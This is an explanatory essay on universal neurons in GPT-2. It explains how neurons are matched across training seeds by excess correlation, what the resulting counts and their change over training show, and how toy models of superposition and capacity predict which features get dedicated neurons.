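# Universal neurons in GPT-2 as a test of theories about dedicated neurons

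## Neurons, features and why random seeds can test a theory

A neuron in a language model takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum through a nonlinear function and outputs the result. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has tens of thousands of neurons even in its smaller versions. A neuron is universal if it has a close counterpart in other copies of the same model, which share its architecture and training text and differ only in the random numbers from which training began. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that only 1 to 5% of neurons meet their threshold for universality.

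That small fraction interests researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, because several theories predict which properties of a text should have a dedicated neuron. Such predictions are hard to check in a real language model, and the recurring neurons offer one of the few ways to try.

### What one neuron reads and writes

GPT-2 is a transformer. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. For each position in the text, it keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Feed-forward (MLP) layers, which contain the neurons, work on each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the final vector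 into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

The beginning-of-sequence token comes before the text and carries no information about it. Attention heads often place nearly all their attention on this token, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as a way of switching a head off. Some neurons also respond almost exclusively to it.

The feed-forward layer computes

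MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the residual stream vector after normalisation, W_in and W_out are learned matrices, and b_in and b_out are learned biases. Neuron number j owns one row of W_in, one entry of b_in and one column of W_out. Its row of input weights, multiplied with x and added to the bias, gives a single number, the pre-activation. The function σ turns that number into the neuron's activation. In GPT-2, σ is the GELU, which multiplies a number z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A pre-activation of 3 comes out as about 2.996 and one of −3 as about −0.004, so large positive values pass almost untouched and large negative values all but vanish. The neuron then adds its column of output weights, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream.

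The input weights and bias therefore determine which texts activate the neuron, and the output weights determine what happens when it activates. Multiplying the output weights by the unembedding approximates the neuron's direct effect on the next-token scores. Gurnee and colleagues used this method to find a neuron, among the 98,304 in GPT-2 medium, that lowers the scores of tokens containing an opening parenthesis.

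### One feature or several

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, by any arrangement of neurons, such as "the current token is the word *on*" or "the previous token contains a comma". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and leaned towards the last, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. They acknowledged that this is slightly circular. The circularity is a real problem here, because the definition assumes that dedicated neurons reliably appear, which is what a comparison of training runs is supposed to test. The looser definition is safer because it doesn't make that assumption.

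The most common type of universal neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found was the unigram neuron, which activates approximately if and only if the current token is one particular word or word-piece, such as "on". (The model receives "on" as one of four tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space precedes it, and some neurons respond differently to these variants.) A neuron that activates only for "on" is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one feature. A neuron that activated for "on", for four-digit years and for the names of places in Canada would be polysemantic, because it would respond to several unrelated features. If a later layer received only this neuron's activation, that activation could not be used to determine which of the three was in the text.

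Real networks contain neurons like the imaginary one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite it, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share.

The leading explanation of such mixtures is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features. It could represent "on" along (1, 0), years along (0, 1) and Canadian places along (0.6, 0.8). When the text contains only a year, the activations are (0, 1), and a later layer that checks for Canadian places gets a reading of 0.8 even though none is present. This false reading is called interference.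 Three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so each overlap can be small in a wide layer. Features that rarely occur together also rarely interfere, and the nonlinearity can filter out weak false signals.

A dedicated neuron uses all its capacity to represent one feature. In the example above, "on" lies exactly along the first neuron, but that neuron is not dedicated because Canadian places also activate it at 0.6. Whether a neuron is monosemantic depends on what it responds to, which an observer can check on a sample of text. The same check can't establish that a neuron is dedicated, because that depends on how the network has divided up its capacity. A neuron that responds only to "on" across a large sample might still carry a share of some feature too rare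 to appear there.

Olah and colleagues also found what looks like superposition in InceptionV1. One layer contains a clean car detector, built from window features above and wheel features below. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, so a later layer can still separate them. They suggested that the network saves neurons this way, "conserving them for more important tasks", which amounts to a rough theory that more important features get dedicated neurons.

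Polysemantic neurons can also arise without a shortage of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists two other possible causes. The features may be at right angles to one another but not aligned with individual neurons, or noise during training, such as randomly dropping units, may cause the network to spread each feature over several neurons.

### Why individual neurons might be special

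Features may not line up with neurons at all. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, explain why using a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, f(x) = W₂W₁x. If the middle layer is rotated by any rotation matrix O and the next layer applies the inverse, the output W₂O⁻¹OW₁x is the same as before. Every unit in the middle layer now responds to something different, so it would be pointless to ask what a single unit represents in such a network.

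The nonlinearity removes this freedom. GELU acts on each neuron's pre-activation separately, so rotating a vector and then applying GELU generally gives a different result from applying GELU and then rotating. This distinguishes the directions of individual neurons from all others, and Elhage and colleagues call such a set of directions a privileged basis. Feed-forward layers have a privileged basis, but the architecture does not impose one on the residual stream, since layers only add to it and read from it linearly. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but does not guarantee that they will, and superposition makes alignment less likely.

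Brown and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to a layer before its nonlinearity, froze that layer, retrained everything above it, and repeated this layer by layer. Retraining did not restore the accuracy, which fell about as much as when the same layers were left at random, untrained weights. So the directions that a trained network uses do matter, at least in that network.

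Shuffling the neurons within a layer, and shuffling the output weights to match, still leaves the network's function exactly the same. There is therefore no reason to expect neuron 17 in one training run to correspond to neuron 17 in another, so finding the same neuron in both runs requires a search.

### What a change of seed leaves fixed

The seed is the random number that fixes a training run's initial weights. Gurnee and colleagues compared five runs of GPT-2 small with one another, and did the same for five runs of GPT-2 medium. Runs of the same size shared an architecture and a dataset, which they considered the most favourable case for finding the same neurons in different models. They assume that changing the seed is the smallest change one can make to a model. If so, the overlap between models that differ only in seed is a rough upper limit on the overlap between models that also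 differ in size, data or design.

Comparing runs with different random seeds can also test theories about which features get dedicated neurons. A feature occurs equally often in the training text of every run, and it should help predict the next token by nearly the same amount. If quantities like these determine which features get a neuron, the same features should get one in every run. If the choice depends on the random starting weights, the features should differ between runs.

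The inference can fail in both directions. Two runs might happen to assign a neuron to the same mixture of features, so a polysemantic neuron would recur. One run might dedicate a neuron to "on" while another spreads "on" across a dozen neurons, so the feature would recur but the neuron would not. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish several ways networks can be alike. They may produce the same outputs, follow the same algorithm, hold the same information, or contain the same specialised parts. Matching neurons one by one tests the last of these, and two networks could fail that test while being alike in all the other ways.

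### The universality hypothesis and the vision networks

The idea that separately trained networks develop the same internals is older than GPT-2. Olah and colleagues gave it its best-known form in 2020, as the third of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. As evidence, which they described as anecdotal, they pointed to detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, both of which they had seen in four families of image classifier. They also noted that a detector of fur and a detector of dog bodies will activate on many of the same pictures without being the same feature, which is a difficulty for every later study based on correlation.

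Before the GPT-2 study, systematic comparisons, mostly of vision networks, gave mixed results. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (*Convergent Learning*, 2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different initial weights. All had nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers matched each neuron in one copy to the neuron in the same layer of another copy whose activations correlated best with its own. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

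In the first two layers, many neurons without a one-to-one match could still be predicted by a weighted sum of a few neurons in the other network, on average 4.7 in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share small subspaces but divide them among neurons differently. For example, one network might represent human faces with six neurons and another with five. They also suggested, anticipating the later theories, that each neuron that did match one to one might be "important enough, independent enough, or privileged enough in some other way to be relearned".

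Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) were more pessimistic in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They let whole groups of neurons match each other. Two groups match if the activations of every neuron in either group are, within a set tolerance, a linear combination of the activations in the other. Even so, most convolutional layers showed very low similarity between seeds, close to zero in deep networks, and almost no single neuron had a partner. Layers near the input and output were more similar, which they attributed to the shared images and labels. They left open whether the networks really differ so much or whether their measure was unsuitable. The doubt is fair, because a neuron that the other network reproduces well but just outside the tolerance counts as no match.

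Brown and colleagues, who had shown that the neuron basis matters, found little similarity in that basis between training runs. After they reordered the neurons to match as closely as possible, the correlation between two trained networks hardly changed as they widened the layers up to 32-fold. In all but the narrowest networks, it was lower than the correlation between two untrained networks. But this correlation is an average over whole layers, so a few strongly matched neurons in each layer would barely change it.

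Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for such a minority in *Rosetta Neurons*. They fed pictures from an image generator to the generator itself and several other vision models, and kept the units that were among each other's nearest neighbours in every pairing with the generator. These included units for edges and for faces, often several for the same concept. A unit's nearest neighbours may still not be very similar to it, and a search designed to collect matches is poor evidence of how common they are. But the results show that some units have recognisable counterparts even across different kinds of model. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has since extended the search to language models from different families, such as Pythia, Qwen and OPT.

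The vision work thus found that a minority of neurons reappear, but it produced no agreed explanation of what sets them apart. Elhage and colleagues provided a possible explanation. In their small artificial networks, the most important features had their own dimensions, while the others shared dimensions or were not represented. GPT-2 has a handful of recurring neurons, so it can be used to test this explanation on a model of real text. The test is whether the neurons that recur are those for the features that the theory predicts will have a dedicated neuron.

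## How neurons are matched across seeds and how many recur

That test requires a way to identify neurons that recur across runs. Gurnee and colleagues counted two neurons as a match if their activations rose and fell on the same tokens of a large body of text. Comparing input weights directly would not work. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so two neurons with the same role in different runs can have entirely different weights.

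### Five runs and 100 million tokens

The models came from a replication of GPT-2 published in 2021. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total, and GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096, or 98,304. Each size has five runs, labeled a to e. Gurnee and colleagues searched runs b, c, d and e for counterparts of the neurons in run a, so every count describes the neurons of run a. They repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, a model from an open research family with the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small.

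The models processed 100 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile, a large public collection of many kinds of text, in passages of 512 tokens. The correlations exclude padding, line breaks and the beginning-of-sequence token. A neuron's activation on the beginning-of-sequence token is the same in every passage because nothing comes before it, so including it would have repeated one value about 195,000 times in each neuron's data.

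### The best match in each run

For a neuron i in run a and a neuron j in another run, the Pearson correlation is

ρ(i, j) = E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

where vᵢ is neuron i's activation on a token, μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations, and E is the average over all tokens. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences of scale, so a neuron can match another whose activations are ten times as large.

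Two neurons can have a fairly high correlation even if one responds to one feature and the other to two. Suppose, as an idealised case, that each neuron is either active or inactive, and rarely active. Their correlation is then roughly the number of tokens that activate both, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers that activate each. If one neuron activates only for the word "on", and its counterpart in another run activates for "on" and, equally often, for four-digit years, the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the counterpart responded to "on" and three other features, each as common as "on", the correlation would still be 0.5.

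Gurnee and colleagues computed this correlation between every neuron in run a and every neuron in each other run, regardless of layer. For GPT-2 medium, that means about 9.7 billion neuron pairs per comparison between runs. For each neuron in run a, they then kept the highest correlation in each of the four other runs, which gives four best matches. They compared signed correlations rather than magnitudes, so a neuron whose activation falls whenever another's rises does not count as its match.

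### The randomly mixed baseline

A neuron's best match can be high simply because it is the maximum of tens of thousands of correlations. It can also be high if the neuron responds to something so widespread that many directions in the other network correlate with it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore estimated how high the best match would be if individual neurons were no different from other directions in the network.

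They multiplied the activations V of all the neurons in one layer of the other run by a square matrix R of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Each row of RV gives the activations of an artificial unit, which are a randomly weighted sum of the activations of all the neurons in the layer. A layer yields as many of these units as it has neurons, so the search for the best match has the same number of candidates as before.

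Multiplying by such a matrix is almost the same as rotating the layer, because in thousands of dimensions, rows of random numbers are nearly equal in length and nearly at right angles. The mixtures therefore contain the same information as the neurons, but along different directions. In a network without a privileged basis, the mixtures should match the neurons of run a about as well as the real neurons do.

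Subtracting the baseline distinguishes a feature that another run aligns with one neuron from a feature that it only represents somewhere in the layer. Suppose that one layer of run b contains a neuron for "on" and 3,071 neurons that have nothing to do with it, all uncorrelated and equally variable. A random mixture of these neurons typically has a correlation of around 1/√3072, or 0.02, with the "on" neuron, and even the best of the 3,072 mixtures reaches only about 0.06. The "on" neuron in run a would therefore have a best match near 1 and a baseline near 0.06. If run b instead spread "on" evenly over the whole layer, no single neuron would follow the word better than the best mixture does, and subtracting the baseline would leave nothing.

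Baselines can be much higher in real layers, where neurons are correlated with one another and some vary far more than others. Sampling noise adds almost nothing, since two unrelated neurons would typically have a chance correlation of only about 0.0001 over 100 million independent tokens. A baseline well above that reflects something the two networks share. It may be highest for neurons that respond to common properties of text, which would make it harder for dense features to qualify as universal. A later section examines this possibility.

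### Excess correlation

The excess correlation of neuron i is the average difference between its best match and its best baseline match:

ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ [ maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ̄(i, j) ]

Here M is the set of other runs, so |M| = 4, and the sum is over each run m in M. The left maximum is over all neurons in run m, the right maximum is over all its mixtures, and ρ̄ is a correlation with a mixture.

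For example, a hypothetical neuron might have best matches of 0.82, 0.79, 0.85 and 0.80 in runs b to e, with baselines of 0.21, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.20. The differences are 0.61, 0.60, 0.63 and 0.60, and their average, 0.61, is the neuron's excess correlation. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so this one qualifies. With baselines of about 0.2, a neuron needs an average best match above about 0.7 to qualify.

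This is a stricter standard than Li and colleagues used for their image classifiers. They accepted a correlation of 0.5 and did not subtract a baseline. But they searched only the corresponding layer of the other network, while the GPT-2 search covered all layers. The percentages from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

A universal neuron need not have a counterpart in every run, because the formula takes an average. For example, a neuron with best matches of 0.95 in three runs and 0.20 in the fourth, against baselines of 0.20 throughout, has an excess correlation of 0.56 and would count as universal, although the fourth run has no similar neuron.

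### Computing billions of correlations

Storing every activation of every neuron and computing the correlations afterwards would take an impractical amount of space. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this with a streaming computation, which processes the text in pieces and keeps only running totals. It relies on another way of writing the Pearson correlation of two neurons with activations x and y on n tokens:

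ρ = (Σxy − n·x̄·ȳ) / (√(Σx² − n·x̄²) · √(Σy² − n·ȳ²))

where x̄ and ȳ are the means. Suppose that the activations on three tokens are 0, 0 and 3 for one neuron and 0, 1 and 4 for the other. The means are 1 and 5/3, the sums of squares are 9 and 17, and the sum of products is 12. The numerator is 12 − 5 = 7, the denominator is √6 · √8.67, or about 7.21, and the correlation is 0.97. A fourth token would change the totals, and the program could then discard its activations.

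For each pair of runs, the program needs a mean and a sum of squares for every neuron, plus a sum of products for every pair of neurons. In GPT-2 medium, the sums of products form a table with about 9.7 billion entries. The table's size doesn't depend on the length of the text, but it grows with the square of the number of neurons. Two reasons why Gurnee and colleagues studied only small models are the size of this table and the expense of training several large models from different seeds.

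### The counts

The table gives the percentage and number of neurons whose excess correlation is above 0.5 in each model's reference run.

| Model | Neurons | Universal (share) | Universal (number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,534 |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.27% | 1,253 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 464 |

Gurnee and colleagues report 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium and give their share as 1.23%, but 1,253 of the model's 98,304 neurons is 1.27%. The table uses 1.27%, though the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

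By this measure, GPT-2 small has more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, although GPT-2 medium has 2.7 times as many neurons in total. If both models had dedicated neurons for the same features, and the larger one just had more for additional features, the larger one should have at least as many universal neurons as the smaller one.

Gurnee and colleagues consider whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 small but fewer than a third as many universal ones. The distribution of excess correlations in Pythia-160M is almost identical to that in GPT-2 medium, so GPT-2 small is the exception among the three. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M also differ in their training data (web pages for GPT-2, the Pile for Pythia) and in how they encode token position, and only the GPT-2 runs used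 dropout, which sets random values to zero during training. None of these differences can explain the gap between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, because those two models share all three features. A later section covers more recent results from larger models.

GPT-2 small also contains more neurons whose weights closely resemble those of another neuron in the same run, which affects the method's count.

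### Several neurons can share one match

The search finds the best match for each neuron in run a separately, so several neurons can share the same match. If run a has five neurons for "on" and run b has one, all five can match that one neuron and count as universal. Searching from run b to run a would find only one universal neuron for "on".

*Rosetta Neurons* also used Pearson correlation, according to a summary by the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group. Its search was stricter because a match had to hold in both directions. If two units had to be each other's single nearest neighbour, no unit could have more than one counterpart, and four of the five "on" neurons would drop out.

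Duplicate neurons are common enough to affect the counts. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many they saw, including several neurons for the same word and 105 that respond to the beginning-of-sequence token. The correlations exclude that token, so any of the 105 that count as universal must qualify through their much weaker activity on other tokens. Very few duplicates had nearly identical weights, so most are not copies of one another.

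There are therefore at most as many distinct recurring behaviours as universal neurons, and probably far fewer. The 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium might represent a few hundred features or close to a thousand, and the published counts are not enough to tell which. This complicates theories about dedicated neurons, because they usually predict whether a feature gets its own neuron, not how many it gets.

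### Agreement between runs and depth

A neuron's best matches in the four other runs are usually about equally strong. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted each neuron's lowest best-match score from its highest. In GPT-2 medium, this difference averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones. The figure for universal neurons is more informative, because most neurons match nothing well in any run and their scores have little room to vary. A typical universal neuron might have scores between 0.75 and 0.85, so probably few have good counterparts in three runs and none in the fourth, though the averaging formula permits this.

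Whether a neuron in run a has a counterpart in run b largely predicts whether it has one in the other runs. If recurrence were largely luck, a neuron would often have a counterpart in run b and none in run c. Something the runs share, such as the text or the architecture, must therefore strongly influence which neurons recur.

For each layer of run a, Gurnee and colleagues also calculated what share of its neurons had their best match in each layer of the other runs. The best matches clustered in layers at about the same depth, although the method allows a neuron in layer 3 to match one in layer 20. The calculation includes all neurons, not just the universal ones, so even many of the weaker matches seem to reflect some real similarity. The weakly matched neurons may still do different things, because activations in layers at the same depth may resemble each other in more general ways.

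The pattern fits what the universal neurons respond to, since those for single words sit mostly in the first two layers and those that respond to the previous token are most common in layers 4 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that studies of larger models could use the pattern to reduce computation by comparing only neighbouring layers. In a model with 24 layers, comparing each layer with only its counterpart and the layers directly above and below would reduce the number of layer pairs from 576 to 70.

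### What the threshold does

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. The published version of their paper (June 2024) adds a graph of how the count changes with the threshold. The preprint concludes that only about 1 to 5% of neurons are universal and treats this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does. The published version is more cautious, concluding only that 1 to 5% of neurons "pass a certain threshold of universality".

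In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined five runs of GPT-2 small after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (updates of the model's weights), or 25, 50 and 75% of the training run. The table gives the percentage of neurons whose excess correlation exceeded each of three thresholds.

| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
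| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At 300,000 steps, these percentages amount to about 4,180 neurons at a threshold of 0.4, 2,100 at 0.5 and 890 at 0.6. Lowering the threshold from 0.5, the cutoff for calling a neuron universal, to 0.4 roughly doubles the count, and raising it to 0.6 cuts the count by more than half.

If neurons came in two clearly separate kinds, those that recur and those that don't, the count should hardly change over some range of thresholds. No such range appears between 0.4 and 0.6, so neurons just above and just below 0.5 probably have much in common, and any contrast between "universal" and "non-universal" neurons depends on the threshold chosen. There could still be a sharp distinction within the networks themselves that correlation blurs. For example, two runs could both dedicate a neuron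 to "on", but one of the neurons could also respond weakly to "onto".

### Universal neurons during training

In the same measurements, GPT-2 small had about 1,750 universal neurons at 100,000 steps, 83% of the roughly 2,100 it had at 300,000. Most of that increase came before the halfway point of training, when the count reached about 2,050. Nandan and colleagues describe this as early emergence with steady growth, most noticeably in the deeper layers, but growth had nearly stopped between the last two measurements. Their earliest measurement came a quarter of the way through training, so it can't show whether the first universal neurons formed within a few hundred steps or after tens of thousands.

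The share of 5.71% at 300,000 steps is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT-2 small. The two studies did not measure quite the same thing, so the difference does not show that universal neurons disappear in the last quarter of training.

The two papers define universal neurons differently. In the July 2025 version of their paper, from which these percentages come, Nandan and colleagues apply the 0.5 threshold to each pair of runs separately and then average the resulting shares. Gurnee and colleagues average the excess correlation over the four other runs and then apply the threshold once. A neuron whose excess correlations with the four runs are 0.55, 0.52, 0.45 and 0.40 has an average of 0.48, so it is not universal by the earlier definition. By the later one it is universal in two of the four comparisons and adds half a neuron to the average count. Similarly,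 a neuron whose average is just above 0.5 can count as less than one neuron by the later definition. But more neurons are just below 0.5 than just above it, so applying the threshold pair by pair should raise the total slightly. The best matches vary little between runs, so this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Nandan and colleagues also used different text: 5 million tokens rather than 100 million, from a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. That is enough for a neuron that responds to a common word, but a feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear only about five times, compared with about 100 in the larger sample. With so few occurrences, a few accidental agreements could noticeably change a correlation. The trend over training is more reliable than the comparison between the studies, because the definition and the source of the text stayed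 the same at all three points.

Even if the total stays stable, many neurons could become universal while others stop being universal. Nandan and colleagues therefore calculated persistence, the probability that a universal neuron is still universal later in training. This requires no matching, because each neuron keeps its number within a layer throughout a run. They found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal, compared with the fewer than 6% expected if universality were reassigned at random between measurements.

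The set of universal neurons still changes somewhat. If exactly 80% persisted, about 1,400 of the 1,750 neurons that were universal at 100,000 steps would still be universal at 200,000, and about 650 others would have joined them. The threshold probably explains part of this turnover. Many neurons have correlations close to 0.5, so a small change can move one across the threshold even if it still responds to almost the same inputs.

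Persistence is lowest in layers 2 to 5 and higher in the layers before and after them. In the last two layers (10 and 11, counting from zero), it is consistently above 90%. Persistence is also higher from 200,000 to 300,000 steps than from 100,000 to 200,000, which suggests that the set of universal neurons becomes more stable as training continues. Nandan and colleagues take the pattern across layers to mean that the early and late layers contain the more stable features. This may be because these layers are closest to the input tokens and the tokens to be predicted, which are the same in every run, while the middle layers compute intermediate results that can be arranged differently in each run. Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why they found greater similarity near the input and output of vision networks.

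High persistence alone does not show that universal neurons are special. Any two checkpoints from the same training run are likely to be similar, and a neuron with no counterpart in other seeds may keep its own mixture of features just as consistently. Testing this would require correlating each neuron's activations at 100,000 steps with its activations at 300,000 and comparing universal neurons with the rest. Nandan and colleagues instead removed neurons from each group and measured how the model's predictions changed, which is evidence about whether the recurring neurons are the important ones.

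## The view that recurring neurons hold the most important features

The best-known explanation of recurring neurons is that they carry the features that most improve the model's predictions. A dedicated neuron for such a feature is worthwhile whatever random weights a run starts with, so every run should produce one. Less important features can share neurons in many ways that work about equally well, so the shared neurons should differ between runs.

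Two findings from the GPT-2 runs fit this explanation, though both could have other causes. A neuron with a counterpart in one other run usually has one in all of them, and the number of universal neurons is already close to its later level a quarter of the way through training. The explanation assumes that networks reserve neurons for important features, and the evidence for that comes from toy models, which are small, artificial networks where researchers can choose the features and how important each one is.

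### A network with known features

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on lists of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, in which each number is a feature. A feature is absent (its number is 0) with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 − S. The network squeezes the n features into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them:

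h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Column i of W is the direction along which the network stores feature i. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. An error on a feature of importance 2 costs twice as much as the same error on a feature of importance 1.

With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed two pairs, and the features in each pair shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The fifth was still not represented. At 90% sparsity, all five features shared the two dimensions, their directions forming a pentagon. A feature can therefore have a dedicated dimension, share one or go unrepresented.

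The main support for the importance account is the order in which features began to share dimensions. In a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the less important features started sharing first as sparsity rose, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions longest.

### Two features competing for one dimension

The smallest case that Elhage and colleagues analysed has two features and one dimension. The features could be "on" (the current token is the word "on") and "comma" (the previous token contains a comma). The network can use the dimension for either feature alone, or for both by storing "on" as +1 and "comma" as −1.

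If "on" and "comma" share a dimension and only one is present, the reconstruction is exact, because ReLU sets the absent feature's negative value to zero. If both are present, they partly cancel, and the network underestimates each by the smaller of the two values. When both features have density p and the bias b is zero, the average loss from sharing is p²(I₁ + I₂)/6. If "on" has the dimension to itself, the network reconstructs it perfectly but always outputs the average value for "comma", so the average loss is I₂(p/3 − p²/4). The table compares the two losses, with the importance of "comma" set to 1.

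| Density of each feature | Importance of "on" | Loss if "on" has the dimension | Loss if they share | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | Dedicated |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | Shared |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.0308 | 0.0350 | Dedicated |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.0033 | 0.0004 | Shared |

Sharing a dimension causes little error when features are rare, because errors occur only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². One feature can still get the dimension to itself if it is much more important than the other. At a density of 0.1, "on" must be more than 17.5 times as important as "comma" for this to happen, and at 0.01 almost 200 times.

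### When a dimension is also a neuron

A feature's dedicated dimension in this network need not line up with any single neuron, because the hidden layer h has no nonlinearity and so no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore built two variants with a ReLU in the hidden layer, and in these the features did line up with neurons.

One variant performs the same reconstruction task with h = ReLU(Wx). In a version with ten features and five neurons, each feature was three-quarters as important as the one before. At densities of 0.5 and above, all five neurons were monosemantic. Between about 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features each had their own neuron, while the next three shared the remaining two. Two neurons were monosemantic at a density of 0.15, one at 0.12 and none at 0.08 or below.

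Elhage and colleagues consider this variant flawed, because the hidden ReLU does nothing useful for the task and training tends to find weights that bypass it. In the other variant, features can now be negative and the network must output their absolute values, which requires the nonlinearity. One neuron can handle a feature's positive values and another its negative values, so each feature takes two neurons when features don't share neurons.

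They trained this variant with 100 features and 40 neurons. All the neurons were monosemantic at a density of 0.3, and a few were slightly mixed at 0.1. At 0.03, a few highly polysemantic neurons carried features of low importance, while the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. This result is relevant evidence for the importance account because it concerns neurons and a task that requires them.

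By a density of 0.001, however, every neuron was highly polysemantic. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before, so the most important of the 100 had about four billion times the weight of the least important, yet even it had no dedicated neuron. Many features of real text are rarer still. Elhage and colleagues guess, for example, that language models have information about several of them, although their names probably appear less than once in a million tokens. If GPT-2 has dedicated neurons, they should be for features that are much more common than that or far more important than their closest competitors.

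### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, put the argument in a more general form. They define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The capacity is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to every other feature's, and 0 by definition if the network does not represent the feature. Two features of equal length pointing in opposite directions have a capacity of ½ each. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so once they reach that limit, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it.

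The loss is lowest when no transfer of capacity between features would reduce it. Among features that share dimensions, a little more capacity must therefore lower the loss by the same amount whichever feature receives it. A feature gets a full dimension only if the last bit of capacity it receives lowers the loss at least as much as it would elsewhere. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would lower the loss more elsewhere. This reasoning requires only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that the network can divide capacity in any proportion, so it doesn't depend on the details of one toy model.

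They also found a model in which they could calculate the division exactly. The network has to output a weighted sum of the squares of its input features, where the weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Its hidden neurons square their inputs, and the output adds up the results. If each feature is present a fifth of the time, with values spread evenly around zero, their solution becomes

Cᵢ = (4/3)(vᵢ/λ) − 1/3

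with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any above 1 lowered to 1. The constant λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

For three features with importance 3, 1 and 0.5 and two dimensions, the solution has λ = 1.2 and capacities of 1, 0.78 and 0.22. The most important feature has one dimension to itself and the other two share the second. Extra capacity for either of the sharing features would lower the loss at a rate of 2.88. For the most important feature the rate is 18 even at full capacity, so moving any of its capacity to the others would raise the total loss. If all three were equally important, each would get two-thirds of a dimension. With the original importances, if each feature were present more than 60% of the time, sharing would no longer reduce the loss, and the two most important features would get a dimension each while the third got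 none.

In this model, a feature that is important enough keeps its own dimension however sparse the features become. But when Scherlis and colleagues trained the reconstruction network of Elhage and colleagues with six features and three dimensions, a feature could end up sharing a dimension even if it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen with five dimensions. In that network, importance therefore does less to keep a feature from sharing when there are many features for few dimensions, as there presumably are in GPT-2.

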